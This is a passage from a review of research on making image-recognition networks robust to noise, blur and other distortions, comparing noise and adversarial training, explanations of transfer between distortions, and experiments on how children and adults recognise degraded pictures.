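The way Gontijo Lopes and colleagues selected their networks probably explains much of the gap. They chose the network most robust to Gaussian noise among those with a clean accuracy of at least 76.0%, or the one with the highest clean accuracy if none qualified. The network trained with noise over the whole picture scored 75.6%, so apparently none had qualified, and choosing by clean accuracy favoured very mild noise. The σ of that noise went up to only 0.1, a fifth of the value that later worked best,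 while σ in the patches could go up to 1.0. Their result is therefore good evidence that faint noise helps little with other distortions, but almost no evidence about heavy noise mixed with clean pictures.

### Noise, clouds and bad weather

The closest later test of the original claim comes from Jang and colleagues, who trained VGG-19 on clean pictures and pictures with heavy noise, then tested it on salt-and-pepper noise made with the 2018 study's method.

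They started with a VGG-19 network already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained it further for 20 passes through 20,800 greyscale pictures from their 16 categories. At first, every training picture had the same signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR). Lowering this ratio helped the network tolerate more noise but made it worse on pictures without noise. They then mixed in clean pictures, which prevented this loss. The mixture worked best when the noisy pictures had an SSNR of 0.2. At 0.1, the task became too hard and the network learned less.

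For the main comparison with people, the researchers trained a network on clean pictures and on pictures in both Gaussian and phase-scrambled noise, at SSNRs from 0.2 to 0.99. The network had lower noise thresholds than all 20 people and all eight standard networks in both kinds of noise. It also did better in Gaussian noise than in phase-scrambled noise, as people did but most of the standard networks did not.

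A network trained only on Gaussian noise improved in Gaussian noise but not in phase-scrambled noise, and vice versa. Up to this point, the result agrees with the lack of transfer in the 2018 matrix.

With salt-and-pepper noise, by contrast, the networks trained on Gaussian noise, alone or together with phase-scrambled noise, recognized objects much better than the standard network did. Training on phase-scrambled noise alone improved recognition of pictures reduced to their fine detail but somewhat worsened recognition of blurred ones. Training on both kinds of noise kept that improvement without the loss on blurred pictures.

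Jang and colleagues also tested noise training on real photographs taken in bad weather. They trained a VGG-19 on colour images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A third of the images were clean, a third had Gaussian noise and a third had phase-scrambled noise, with the noisy images at an SSNR of 0.2. They then searched the web for pictures of eight types of vehicle, such as jeeps and trailer trucks, in rain, snow or fog. Three people rated how much the weather obscured each vehicle. The final test had 102 photographs in bad weather and 102 in clear conditions.

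The standard and noise-trained networks did equally well on the clear photographs. In bad weather the noise-trained network did better, and the advantage was statistically significant where the raters had judged the visual noise moderate or strong. This is encouraging because the distortion came from real weather rather than a formula. But the test covered only vehicles. The network had also trained on both kinds of noise, so we can't tell which of the two helped. The cloud-like noise seems more likely to have helped with fog, since the network that Rusak and colleagues trained on pixel noise alone got slightly worse at recognizing objects in artificial fog.

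### The cost on clean pictures

Noise training does not have to reduce clean accuracy, but it often does if the training includes few clean pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports the cost for several maximum values of σ on ImageNet:

| Maximum σ in training | Accuracy on clean test pictures | Accuracy on noisy test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | – |
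| 0.1 | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.6 | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 54.0% |

The noisy test pictures become harder from row to row, because each network was tested on the noise it had trained on. The clean test pictures are the same throughout, and accuracy on them falls steadily. None of these networks had a portion of its training pictures set aside to stay clean. With a maximum σ of 0.4, for example, only one picture in eight received noise with a σ below 0.05.

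When Rusak and colleagues kept half of the pictures clean, ResNet-50 lost just 0.2 points even though σ was 0.5, and Inception v3 gained slightly, from 77.2% to 77.9%. They also started from trained weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clean pictures. Jang and colleagues' experiments with VGG-19 isolate that effect because they used the same starting weights with and without clean pictures.

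Noise training can lower accuracy on clean photographs, likely because a network can suppress pixel noise by ignoring fine detail that it could otherwise use. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested networks on pictures that contained only fine detail. Networks trained with noise over the whole picture did poorly, while those trained with noisy patches did about as well as the standard network. A noisy patch leaves the rest of the picture clean, so training with patches may work much like training on a mix of clean and noisy pictures.

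Training on small pictures seems to work best with less noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, a network trained without noise on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 scored 76.3% on distorted pictures. Training with noise of σ up to 0.1 raised its accuracy to 81.2%, but a maximum of 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%. In a picture this small, a network can average over only a few pixels before it blurs the object itself, so the best amount of noise for ImageNet may be far too much for CIFAR-10.

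### Is milder noise better?

Rusak and colleagues blame the lack of transfer on the severity of the 2018 noise, but a recent comparison makes it doubtful that severity alone is the problem. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, a conference abstract from Jang's former laboratory, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) report training AlexNet and VGG-19 on blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise or artificial bad weather. They measured how much blur and noise each network could tolerate and compared this with the thresholds of 20 people for each distortion.

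Noise training greatly improved tolerance of noise and modestly improved tolerance of blur. Blur training carried over most broadly, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. Training on snow, fog and rain helped noticeably less, and so did training on milder noise. Parde and colleagues therefore think that strong distortion produces the benefit, and that the weather training was too mild. This is plausible for noise, because they varied its strength directly. But weather is also a different kind of distortion from noise, so its weaker effect could have another cause.

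The abstract gives no accuracy figures and describes tests on only blur and noise. Its finding on milder noise fits the very small gain that Gontijo Lopes and colleagues got from noise with a σ of up to 0.1. Its finding that blur training helps with noise is harder to reconcile with earlier work, since Dodge and Karam found in 2017 that blur training slightly lowered VGG-16's accuracy on noisy images.

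### Which difference explains the disagreement?

The studies report noise strength on different scales. Dividing the standard deviation of the noise, measured with black as 0 and white as 1, by the fraction of the picture's contrast that remains puts them on a common scale. For example, an SSNR of 0.2 leaves 20% of the contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 34 out of 255, or 0.13, which gives a strength of 0.67. This calculation does not account for clipping.

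| Study | Starting weights | Clean pictures in training | Training noise and its strength | Tests for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Random | None, or half | Uniform, 0 to 1.7 | Salt-and-pepper noise and seven other kinds of picture, one strength each |
| *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019 | Random | No separate share | Gaussian, 0 to 0.4 | ImageNet-C |
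| Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019 | Random | No separate share, but clean areas around the patches | Gaussian, 0 to 0.1 over the whole picture or 0 to 1.0 in a patch | ImageNet-C |
| Rusak and colleagues, 2020 | Trained on clean ImageNet | Half | Gaussian, 0.5 | ImageNet-C, uniform noise |
| Jang and colleagues, 2021 | Trained on clean ImageNet | Mixed in | Gaussian, 0.67 | Salt-and-pepper noise, phase-scrambled noise, blur, fine detail, bad weather |

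Only some of the 2018 noise was heavier. Five of its eight levels, counting the one without noise, had a strength below 0.5. The sixth, with a width of 0.35, was as strong as the noise with which Jang and colleagues got transfer to salt-and-pepper noise. The heaviest level had a strength of 1.7, and Jang and colleagues' training had begun to work less well at an SSNR of 0.1, which is a strength of 1.5. The noisiest pictures may therefore have done some harm, but none of these studies repeated the 2018 training without them.

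Including clean pictures in the training is not enough to produce transfer either. The 2018 network that trained half the time on clean colour photographs still did no better than chance on images with salt-and-pepper noise.

Starting from trained weights helps somewhat. Rusak and colleagues also tried Gaussian training from random weights, for 120 passes, and got worse results, though they give no figures. But in an appendix to their 2017 paper, Geirhos and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which they continued training standard networks on uniform noise, and this did not help with salt-and-pepper noise. They don't say whether they mixed in clean pictures, so trained weights and clean pictures could still work together, even if neither is enough alone.

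Another difference, according to Jang and colleagues, is that the 2018 study used the same photographs for training and testing. This could make a network look better on the noise it trained on, but it doesn't explain why the network failed in other noise.

The type of training noise may matter more than these papers suggest. The 2018 networks trained on uniform noise, while all the later ones that showed transfer trained on Gaussian noise. Uniform noise could teach a network to estimate an area's true brightness from the midpoint of its darkest and lightest pixels, which works well in uniform noise but fails in salt-and-pepper noise. Gaussian noise could teach it to average the pixels, which gives the best estimate in Gaussian noise and also reduces salt-and-pepper noise, so this rule would be more widely useful. The good results in uniform noise after Gaussian training fit this idea, but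 a proper test would also need to train on uniform noise and test on Gaussian noise, with the same network, clean pictures and noise strength.

Finally, the tests differ in how small an improvement they can detect. ImageNet-C includes mild noise, so a network that tolerates moderately more noise scores higher. The single, hard salt-and-pepper test of 2018 could miss such an improvement. This difference can't explain the whole disagreement, because networks trained directly on salt-and-pepper noise got about 80% right in the 2018 test, so it could have shown a large benefit from training on other noise.

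## What decides which distortions the training helps with?

Rusak and colleagues' noise training made ResNet-50 ten points more accurate on pixelated pictures but two points less accurate on foggy ones. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by the size of the detail a distortion changes and by how closely the distortion resembles something in the training pictures.

### Fine and coarse detail

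Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues subtracted each photograph from its distorted version and split the difference into waves, from coarse to fine (*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, 2019). Pixel noise is equally strong in coarse and fine waves, but it obscures a photograph's fine waves first because they are the weakest. Blur mostly removes fine waves, while fog and low contrast mostly change coarse ones.

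Standard networks can recognise many images from fine detail alone. Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs to leave only detail that people can hardly see, and a network trained on these pictures still labelled about half of them correctly. Noise makes such detail unreliable, so a network trained on noise should learn to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse detail. It should then do better with distortions of fine detail and worse with distortions of coarse detail.

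To check this, they added a single wave to every test picture, at the same total strength each time, and recorded the error rate. Repeating this for each wave maps which waves a network is sensitive to. The standard network made many errors with all but the coarsest waves. The noise-trained network tolerated fine waves far better and the coarsest ones worse. When the added noise contained only very coarse waves, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

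Results on ordinary distortions mostly follow the same pattern. The training noise had a σ of up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and up to 0.4 for ImageNet.

| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 41.9% | 52.2% |
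| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 50.2% | 52.9% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

Training on noise helps with some kinds of blur more than others. Accuracy improved a lot on frosted glass blur, which is rather like noise because it shuffles neighbouring pixels, but hardly changed on defocus blur.

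Noise training must do more than teach a network to ignore fine detail. It must also teach the network to cope with noise in the coarser detail that it still uses, because a filter that removes fine detail helps much less with Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with such a filter in front. Accuracy fell to 40% in fog and 35% at low contrast, and rose to 60% on frosted glass blur. In Gaussian noise, it rose only from 45% to 49%, compared with 70% after noise training.

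They also tried the reverse, a filter that removed some of the coarsest waves. On ImageNet this raised accuracy in fog from 57% to 65% and at low contrast from 44% to 49%, but lowered it in Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect for tasks that depend on texture. Even the mildest fog reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing coarse waves improved it by up to 40%. So reliance on coarse detail seems to be one cause of trouble with fog. But on CIFAR-10 the same kind of filter lowered accuracy on every distortion, so the effect depends on the pictures.

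The losses that noise training causes in fog and at low contrast may be avoidable. Yin and colleagues reserved no clean pictures for training, and their ImageNet network lost ten points in fog and nine at low contrast. The network of Rusak and colleagues, trained with half of its pictures clean, lost far less in fog and nothing at low contrast. The two studies also used different starting weights and noise levels, but *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* also found better results when half of the pictures stayed clean. On distorted pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, a standard network scored 47.5%, one trained with noise on every picture 46.7%, and one trained with noise on half of them 55.2%.

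One experiment counts against an explanation based on frequency alone. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random patterns in which each wave is as strong as it typically is in the benchmark's fog. Training on this noise made a CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of single coarse waves, as expected. But the network was less accurate in fog than the standard one, scoring 91% against 96% at the mildest level and 46% against 74% at the heaviest. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse detail, because coarse detail carries most of a photograph's content. This could explain why the training didn't help, but it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy fell so much.

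### Training on worst-case changes

Adversarial training, which uses calculated perturbations instead of random noise, minimises the loss for the most harmful change δ to each picture:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], where the maximum is over all changes δ no larger than ε

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shifted a network's sensitivity in the same direction as noise training. Accuracy rose from 68% to 83% on images with shot noise and fell from 90% to 73% on images with fog.

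The results on ImageNet were worse, with overall accuracy falling from 39.2% to 29.1% in Rusak and colleagues' test. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 5.8% in fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% at low contrast, and these two distortions account for nearly half of the ten-point loss. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 53.4% on pixelated pictures and from 26.8% to 30.8% in frosted glass blur. The frequency explanation predicts all four changes. It also predicts a gain in Gaussian noise, but accuracy there fell from 29.3% to 20.5%, perhaps partly because the network had become worse at recognizing anything. It got only about 60% of clean photographs right, some 15 points fewer than the standard network.

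*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* attributes poor results from adversarial training to the size of the changes made to the training pictures. Researchers usually allow each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 73.8% on distorted pictures, slightly below the standard network's 74.6%. A limit of one step raised the score to 82.7%. Adversarial training therefore need not lower overall accuracy on distorted pictures, although accuracy in fog and at low contrast still fell. On the 100 ImageNet classes, even the best limit raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

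The same paper explains why such tiny changes can be more useful than random noise on every picture. Gaussian noise over d colour values has a total length close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so noise with a σ of 0.05 almost always moves it by about 2.8, and the network does not train on smaller changes. Adversarial training covers every change up to its limit. It scored up to 83.4% on the distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, against 80.5% for noise on every picture. Adding noise to half of the pictures scored higher, at 85.0%, but the benchmark itself contains Gaussian noise, which gave this method an advantage.

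### Distortions as points in a network's feature space

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie studied how transfer depends on the resemblance between the changes used in training and the distortions used in testing. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), they trained CIFAR-10 networks on simple changes to pictures and tested them on motion blur, which was not in the training. Geometric changes such as shifts helped a great deal, and colour changes did not help at all. The training overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and slightly shifted copies look much like a blur when overlaid.

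To measure resemblance, they turned each distortion t into a point:

f(t) = Eₓ [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Here g(x) is the activity that picture x produces in the last hidden layer of a network trained without these distortions. The formula subtracts the activity for the clean picture from the activity for the distorted one and averages the difference over 100 pictures. Two distortions are close if they change the network's activity in the same direction and by the same amount, however different their pixels are.

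The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a test distortion is then

d = min ‖ f(a) − E_c [ f(c) ] ‖, where the minimum is over all training samples a

E_c[f(c)] is the average point of the test distortion c. Of 100,000 random samples from the training scheme, the measure uses only the one nearest to that point.

An invented example shows why the average sample would be a poor guide. Suppose impulse noise lies at (10, 0) and motion blur at (0, 10). If training uses equal shares of both, the average is at (5, 5), which is 7.1 from impulse noise. If the share of impulse noise drops to 10%, the average moves to (1, 9), which is 12.7 away. The nearest sample is very close to impulse noise in both cases. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share was almost zero. They think this is because networks are good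 at learning from rare examples. A small share had also been enough for uniform noise in the 2018 experiments.

Another experiment used AugMix, which normally produces millions of different combinations of changes. A fixed set of 1,000 random combinations worked just as well as the full method, and about 100 combinations chosen for being close to the test distortions worked slightly better. But even always training on the closest combinations improved results by only about one point, while training on the most distant ones made them about five points worse. Whether the training includes something similar to the test distortions therefore matters much more than how often it does.

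In their main test, Mintun and colleagues took nine simple image changes, five geometric and four of colour, and trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets. For each distortion, they ranked the subsets by their distance to it and by the network's error on it. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions and highest for impulse noise (0.90). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suspect that brightness varies too much from picture to picture for a single average point to represent it.

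Breadth alone could produce part of this correlation, because a larger subset is more likely to include a sample near the distortion and may also make a network more robust in general. But including horizontal shifts greatly reduced the distance to motion blur and hardly affected the distance to impulse noise. Solarizing, which inserts bright pixels, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise and hardly affected the distance to motion blur. Resemblance therefore seems to matter apart from breadth.

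Mintun and colleagues also left a network's weights alone and only re-estimated its normalisation statistics on the altered training pictures. The distance still predicted error, though less well. Similar training pictures therefore probably help partly by putting the network's signals on the right scale.

### A benchmark of dissimilar distortions

If resemblance decides what transfers, a method can do well on ImageNet-C just because its training pictures resemble those in the benchmark. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark. They made 30 new distortions and selected the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, at severities that gave a standard network about the same average error as ImageNet-C. The ten include checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, wave patterns, sparkles and several kinds of noise.

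The table compares ResNet-50 networks on both benchmarks. AutoAugment is a mixture of picture changes that an algorithm selected for accuracy on clean photographs. DeepAugment alters a picture's representation inside another network. An asterisk marks downloaded models that were trained with different settings from the rest.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar distortions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar distortions |
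|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Repainted photographs | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Gaussian noise in a patch | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise* | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment* | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix* | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

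Training with noise in a patch of the image, the method of Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new distortions, an eighth as much. Adversarial noise training kept about two fifths of its ImageNet-C gain on the new distortions. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, the broadest training in the table, kept more than half of a much larger gain. The figures for the downloaded models are less certain because their other training settings may also have affected their errors.

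Even the remaining gains from noise training come largely from one distortion, "blue noise sample", which adds dark pixels and is similar in kind to impulse noise. The two are far apart in the feature space, but Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a failure of their measure. Adversarial noise training cut the error on blue noise sample from 68.6% to 35.8%. Averaged over the other nine distortions, the gain was 0.6 points for adversarial noise and 0.3 for noise in a patch. Adversarial noise training raised the error from 37.5% to 41.0% on brown noise, which is smooth and cloud-like, and from 49.4% to 56.9% on checkerboards.

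To check whether the new distortions are simply harder for any good network, Mintun and colleagues tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to something other than altered training pictures, such as their design or more training data. Three had error rates 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on the new distortions than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had rates 0.1 and 1.1 points higher. By contrast, all seven training methods in the table had higher error rates on the new distortions.

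Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured transfer directly instead of predicting it from features. They trained one network on each distortion, with half of the pictures clean, and divided its accuracy on distorted pictures by its accuracy on clean ones to get its robustness. If G(a→b) is the gain in robustness to b from training on a, the overlap of two distortions is

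O(a, b) = max{ 0, ½ [ G(a→b)/G(b→b) + G(b→a)/G(a→a) ] }

The overlap between two distortions is 1 if training on either one helps with the other as much as direct training on it does, and 0 if there is no transfer. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably. But Dodge and Karam's 2017 figures for noise and blur would give an overlap of 0, if the division by clean accuracy is left out.

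Two simple distortions did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One covers the edges of the picture with a uniform grey or colour, and the other covers a random square. The network trained on adversarial noise did worse on both than a standard ResNet-50. Its corruption error was 58 with covered edges and 71 with a covered square, compared with 53 and 63 for the standard network. On the noise, blur and pixelation of ImageNet-C, it did better, with an error of 60 compared with 81.

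Training on a wide range of distortions works well if the test distortion is similar to some of them. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on every distortion in the benchmark except the one they tested. Accuracy on the omitted distortion rose from 54% with standard training to 90% for impulse noise, and from 82% to 90% for low contrast. The networks tested on impulse noise had trained on several other kinds of pixel noise, which may be why they did so much better on the omitted noise than the 2018 networks.

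Mintun and colleagues recommend treating distortions like any other data, with one group for developing a method and a dissimilar group for the final test. This has become more important as scores on the older benchmarks have risen. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% on the CIFAR-10 version by training on computer-generated pictures repainted in different styles. The standard network of Mintun and colleagues had scored 73%. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues found by trial that these pictures combined well with some other picture changes but not with others.

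### Where the explanations agree and disagree

The noisy patches used in training are close to pixel noise and frosted glass blur in the feature space, and all three mainly affect fine detail. Both explanations therefore predict that training on these patches helps with pixel noise and frosted glass blur but does little for fog.

The two explanations differ on whether training on noise should reduce accuracy in fog. The frequency explanation predicts a loss because the trained network relies more on coarse detail. The similarity explanation predicts no benefit but gives no reason to expect a loss. In the feature space, a clean picture is a distortion of size zero. Yin and colleagues drew σ from zero upwards, so their training still included nearly clean pictures, and the distance to fog should have stayed about the same. Accuracy in fog nevertheless fell by ten points on ImageNet, which fits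 the frequency explanation better.

The frequency explanation also works better for pixelation and JPEG compression, where the minimal sample distance predicted error poorly. Both distortions change mainly fine detail, and noise training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 73% to 90% on pixelation and from 80% to 91% on JPEG compression. The similarity explanation works better for training on distortions other than noise. For example, frequency alone does not readily suggest that training on overlaid, shifted copies of an image prepares a network for motion blur.

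Distortions can be hard to classify by frequency, and recent papers disagree about Gaussian blur. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, call it low-frequency. *FastDINOv2* (2025) puts it in the middle group, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* puts it in the high one. Blur removes fine detail and leaves coarse structure, so the label depends on whether one considers what was removed or what remains. The label affects the prediction, because if blur and noise both count as high-frequency, training on either should help with the other.

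Gao and colleagues found little or no such benefit when they continued training a vision transformer on 10,000 pictures with either blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the heaviest blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy ones, and training on noise helped little or not at all with blur. Rusak and colleagues had raised accuracy on defocus blur from 39% to 47% by training on noise alone. They used heavier noise and far more pictures, which may be why their training also helped with blur.

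Teaching a network to ignore fine detail doesn't always help it recognize objects in noise. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), training a network to respond similarly to a picture and its blurred copy helped considerably with pixelation but lowered accuracy in noise by 1.91%. The details may depend on the network. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) that the frequencies a network is sensitive to vary with its training pictures, training method and design.

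Neither explanation fully accounts for the 2018 result that training on uniform noise did not help with salt-and-pepper noise. Both noises are independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong at every frequency, so under the frequency explanation, training on one should help with the other. The two could be far apart in a network's feature space, as blue noise sample and impulse noise are. But noise training helped with blue noise sample despite that distance, so distance alone would not explain the result.

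A theory of heavy noise also predicts transfer between kinds of noise. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* derives what a very wide, fully connected network learns when noise hides almost all of every training picture. The network gives a new picture the label of the class whose average clean picture matches it best. Only the mean and variance of the noise affect this rule, so uniform and salt-and-pepper noise with the same mean and variance should produce the same network. The theory fits experiments with small pictures of handwritten characters and clothing, where class averages are useful templates. Photographs of dogs in different poses have no such template, and much of the 2018 noise was mild enough to leave individual pixels informative. Under those conditions, a convolutional network could still learn a trick that suits only one kind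 of noise.

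## Are people robust because they too have learned from poor images?

Networks can recognize objects in noise once they have trained on noisy pictures. People may have had similar training, since they see in rain, fog and dim light all their lives. If so, the early experiments compared experienced people with networks trained only on clear photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that experience can't be the whole explanation, because people encounter many distortions in their lifetimes but certainly not all the ones in the experiments. Nobody sees the disarranged "eidolon" images in daily life, for example, yet people recognized far more of them than the networks did. Similarly, someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognize objects at a carnival parade. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that human vision has some generic way of coping with distortions,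 including unfamiliar ones.

By contrast, Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, think that people probably become robust through long experience, including everyday encounters with rain, snow and fog. The alternative they consider is that the ability is inborn, with evolved brain circuits that strengthen useful signals and suppress noise.

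The eidolon argument is compatible with both accounts, because an ability can be both general and learned. It shows only that people don't need practice with each distortion separately. Eidolons may also be less new to people than they seem, because they resemble the view from the corner of the eye, which is how people see most of their surroundings. Confetti hides small parts of an object, much as leaves or snowflakes do. A new distortion can therefore still resemble something familiar, and such a resemblance was enough to help the networks that Mintun and colleagues trained.

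### Children

If robustness takes decades of experience, young children should lose far more accuracy in noise than adults do. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Of the children, 48 saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, 46 saw eidolons, and 52 saw pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Three adults took part in each experiment. In the noisiest pictures, 35% of the pixels were turned black or white. The trials were like the earlier ones in Tübingen, but each picture stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds and the child pointed to an icon on a printed sheet, with no time limit.

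Accuracy rose with age, most between the 4-to-6-year-olds and the 7-to-9-year-olds. But the youngest children also made more mistakes on undistorted pictures, mainly in certain categories. They recognized 36% of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Huber and colleagues therefore divided each group's accuracy on distorted pictures by its accuracy on undistorted ones. By this measure, the youngest children were about as robust as adults in salt-and-pepper noise and nearly as robust with eidolons. They also did better on distorted pictures than VGG-19 and ResNeXt, a later relative of ResNet, both trained on ImageNet. When shape and texture conflicted, the youngest children chose the shape in 88% of the answers that matched either one, compared with 97% for adults.

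Huber and colleagues conclude that robustness is essentially in place by age five. But the adult figures come from only three people per experiment, and the youngest children completed the fewest trials because they could stop after any block of 20 pictures. The experimenters also used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in earlier studies, which gave people some advantage over the networks.

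They then estimated how many images a child has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and looks at a new spot about 2.56 times a second, which gives 254 million fixations. Many of these show nearly the same view, so the total depends on how many count as new images:

| Fixations that count as a new image | Images seen by age five |
|---|---|
| Every one | 254 million |
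| One in 3 (about one a second) | 85 million |
| One in 24 (about one every eight seconds) | 10.6 million |
| One in 60 | 4.2 million |

Huber and colleagues consider the two middle figures the most reasonable. They describe the lowest figure as one new image a minute, but 60 fixations take only about 23 seconds. One image a minute would give a total of 1.7 million images.

ResNeXt went through its 1.28 million training photographs 90 times, so it received 115 million images, counting repeats. Five-year-olds have seen fewer images than that, counting one a second, but were more robust. Most of the networks that matched people had trained on far more images than ResNeXt. BiT-M is a partial exception. It trained on 14 million different photographs, about as many images as a six- or seven-year-old has seen if we count one every eight seconds, and it was about as robust as a child of that age.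 Counting repeats, though, BiT-M received 420 million images.

The estimate makes it unlikely that children are robust just because they have seen an enormous number of images. But it is little help in judging whether poor images made them robust, because it counts clear and poor views alike. ResNeXt's photographs were nearly all clear, while a child's 10 or 85 million images include many that are dim, blurred or partly hidden. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the quality of the training images. They also could not test children under four, who would be the most informative because four-year-olds have already had years of practice.

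Children don't recognise every kind of degraded picture as well as adults do. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024) showed 13 adults and 72 children aged 4 to 12 "two-tone" images, which are photographs that have been smoothed and then reduced to pure black and white. Until the age of about ten, children were much worse than adults at naming these images. Unfamiliar categories can't explain the difference, because children of all ages could name the original greyscale photographs about as well as adults.

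Adults who had failed to recognize a two-tone image could usually recognize it after seeing the original photograph. Four- and five-year-olds benefited much less, even though the photograph faded directly into the two-tone image. When Milne and colleagues asked them to touch a cowboy's hat, many touched some other hat-like shape. The late improvement could come from experience or from the growth of long-range connections in the brain, which continues throughout the first ten years of life. Those connections may matter less in the experiment by Huber and colleagues, where a mask cut processing short.

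### Adults who practise in noise

Jang and Tong tested whether adults can still become more robust. Twenty people practised in four sessions of about an hour each. On each of 800 trials, a new picture gradually emerged from Gaussian noise until the participant stopped it and chose one of 16 categories. The participant then painted over the parts of the picture that had helped, and learned whether the answer was correct.

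Before and after the training, participants also named new pictures shown for 200 milliseconds. Their noise thresholds, here the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR) at which they were right 57% of the time, were lower after the training. What they had learned therefore applied to pictures they had never seen.

In a second experiment, 16 people practised only on eight animal categories and another 16 only on eight categories of objects, such as teapots and jeeps. All 16 people in the animal group improved on new pictures of animals, and 13 of the 16 in the object group improved on objects. Neither group improved significantly on the categories it had not practised. The difference between practised and unpractised categories was clear in the animal group (p = 0.0001) but statistically weak in the object group (p = 0.099).

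Jang and Tong gave six standard networks the same pictures. The networks improved most on the half of the categories they had trained on, but unlike people, they also improved on the other half. The researchers then started again with the standard networks and trained them first on mild noise, at SSNRs of 0.6 to 1, in all 16 categories, until they were about as robust as people had been before training. Training them on heavier noise in half the categories then improved recognition only in that half, as it had in people.

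Experiments with VGG-19 suggest why. When Jang and Tong let only layers 1 to 4 learn, both halves improved by similar amounts. When they let only layers 13 to 19 learn, almost all the improvement was in the trained half. They infer that the early stages of human vision already handled noise well before the experiment, so practice changed only later stages that represent particular kinds of objects.

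The experiment shows that adults can learn to see better in noise, but it doesn't show that they learned the robustness they already had, since someone born with robust vision could also improve with practice. The network results don't settle the question either, because the networks' training on mild noise stands in for whatever made people robust before the experiment. A network with noise suppression built into its early layers would also have little left to gain in mild noise, so it should show the same pattern.

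The narrow gain is also a problem for the view that everyday experience makes people robust. If practice in noise helps only with the practised categories, people would need to see each kind of object in bad conditions. That may not be necessary, because the standard networks' first training in noise also helped with other categories. Early childhood experience could have the same broad effect on people, but an experiment with adults can't test that.

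### Networks trained on blur

Heavy pixel noise is rare in everyday life, but blur is common. Things at other distances than the one a person is looking at are out of focus, and vision becomes coarser away from the centre of gaze. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, therefore trained eight convolutional networks from random weights on ImageNet photographs with different amounts of blur:

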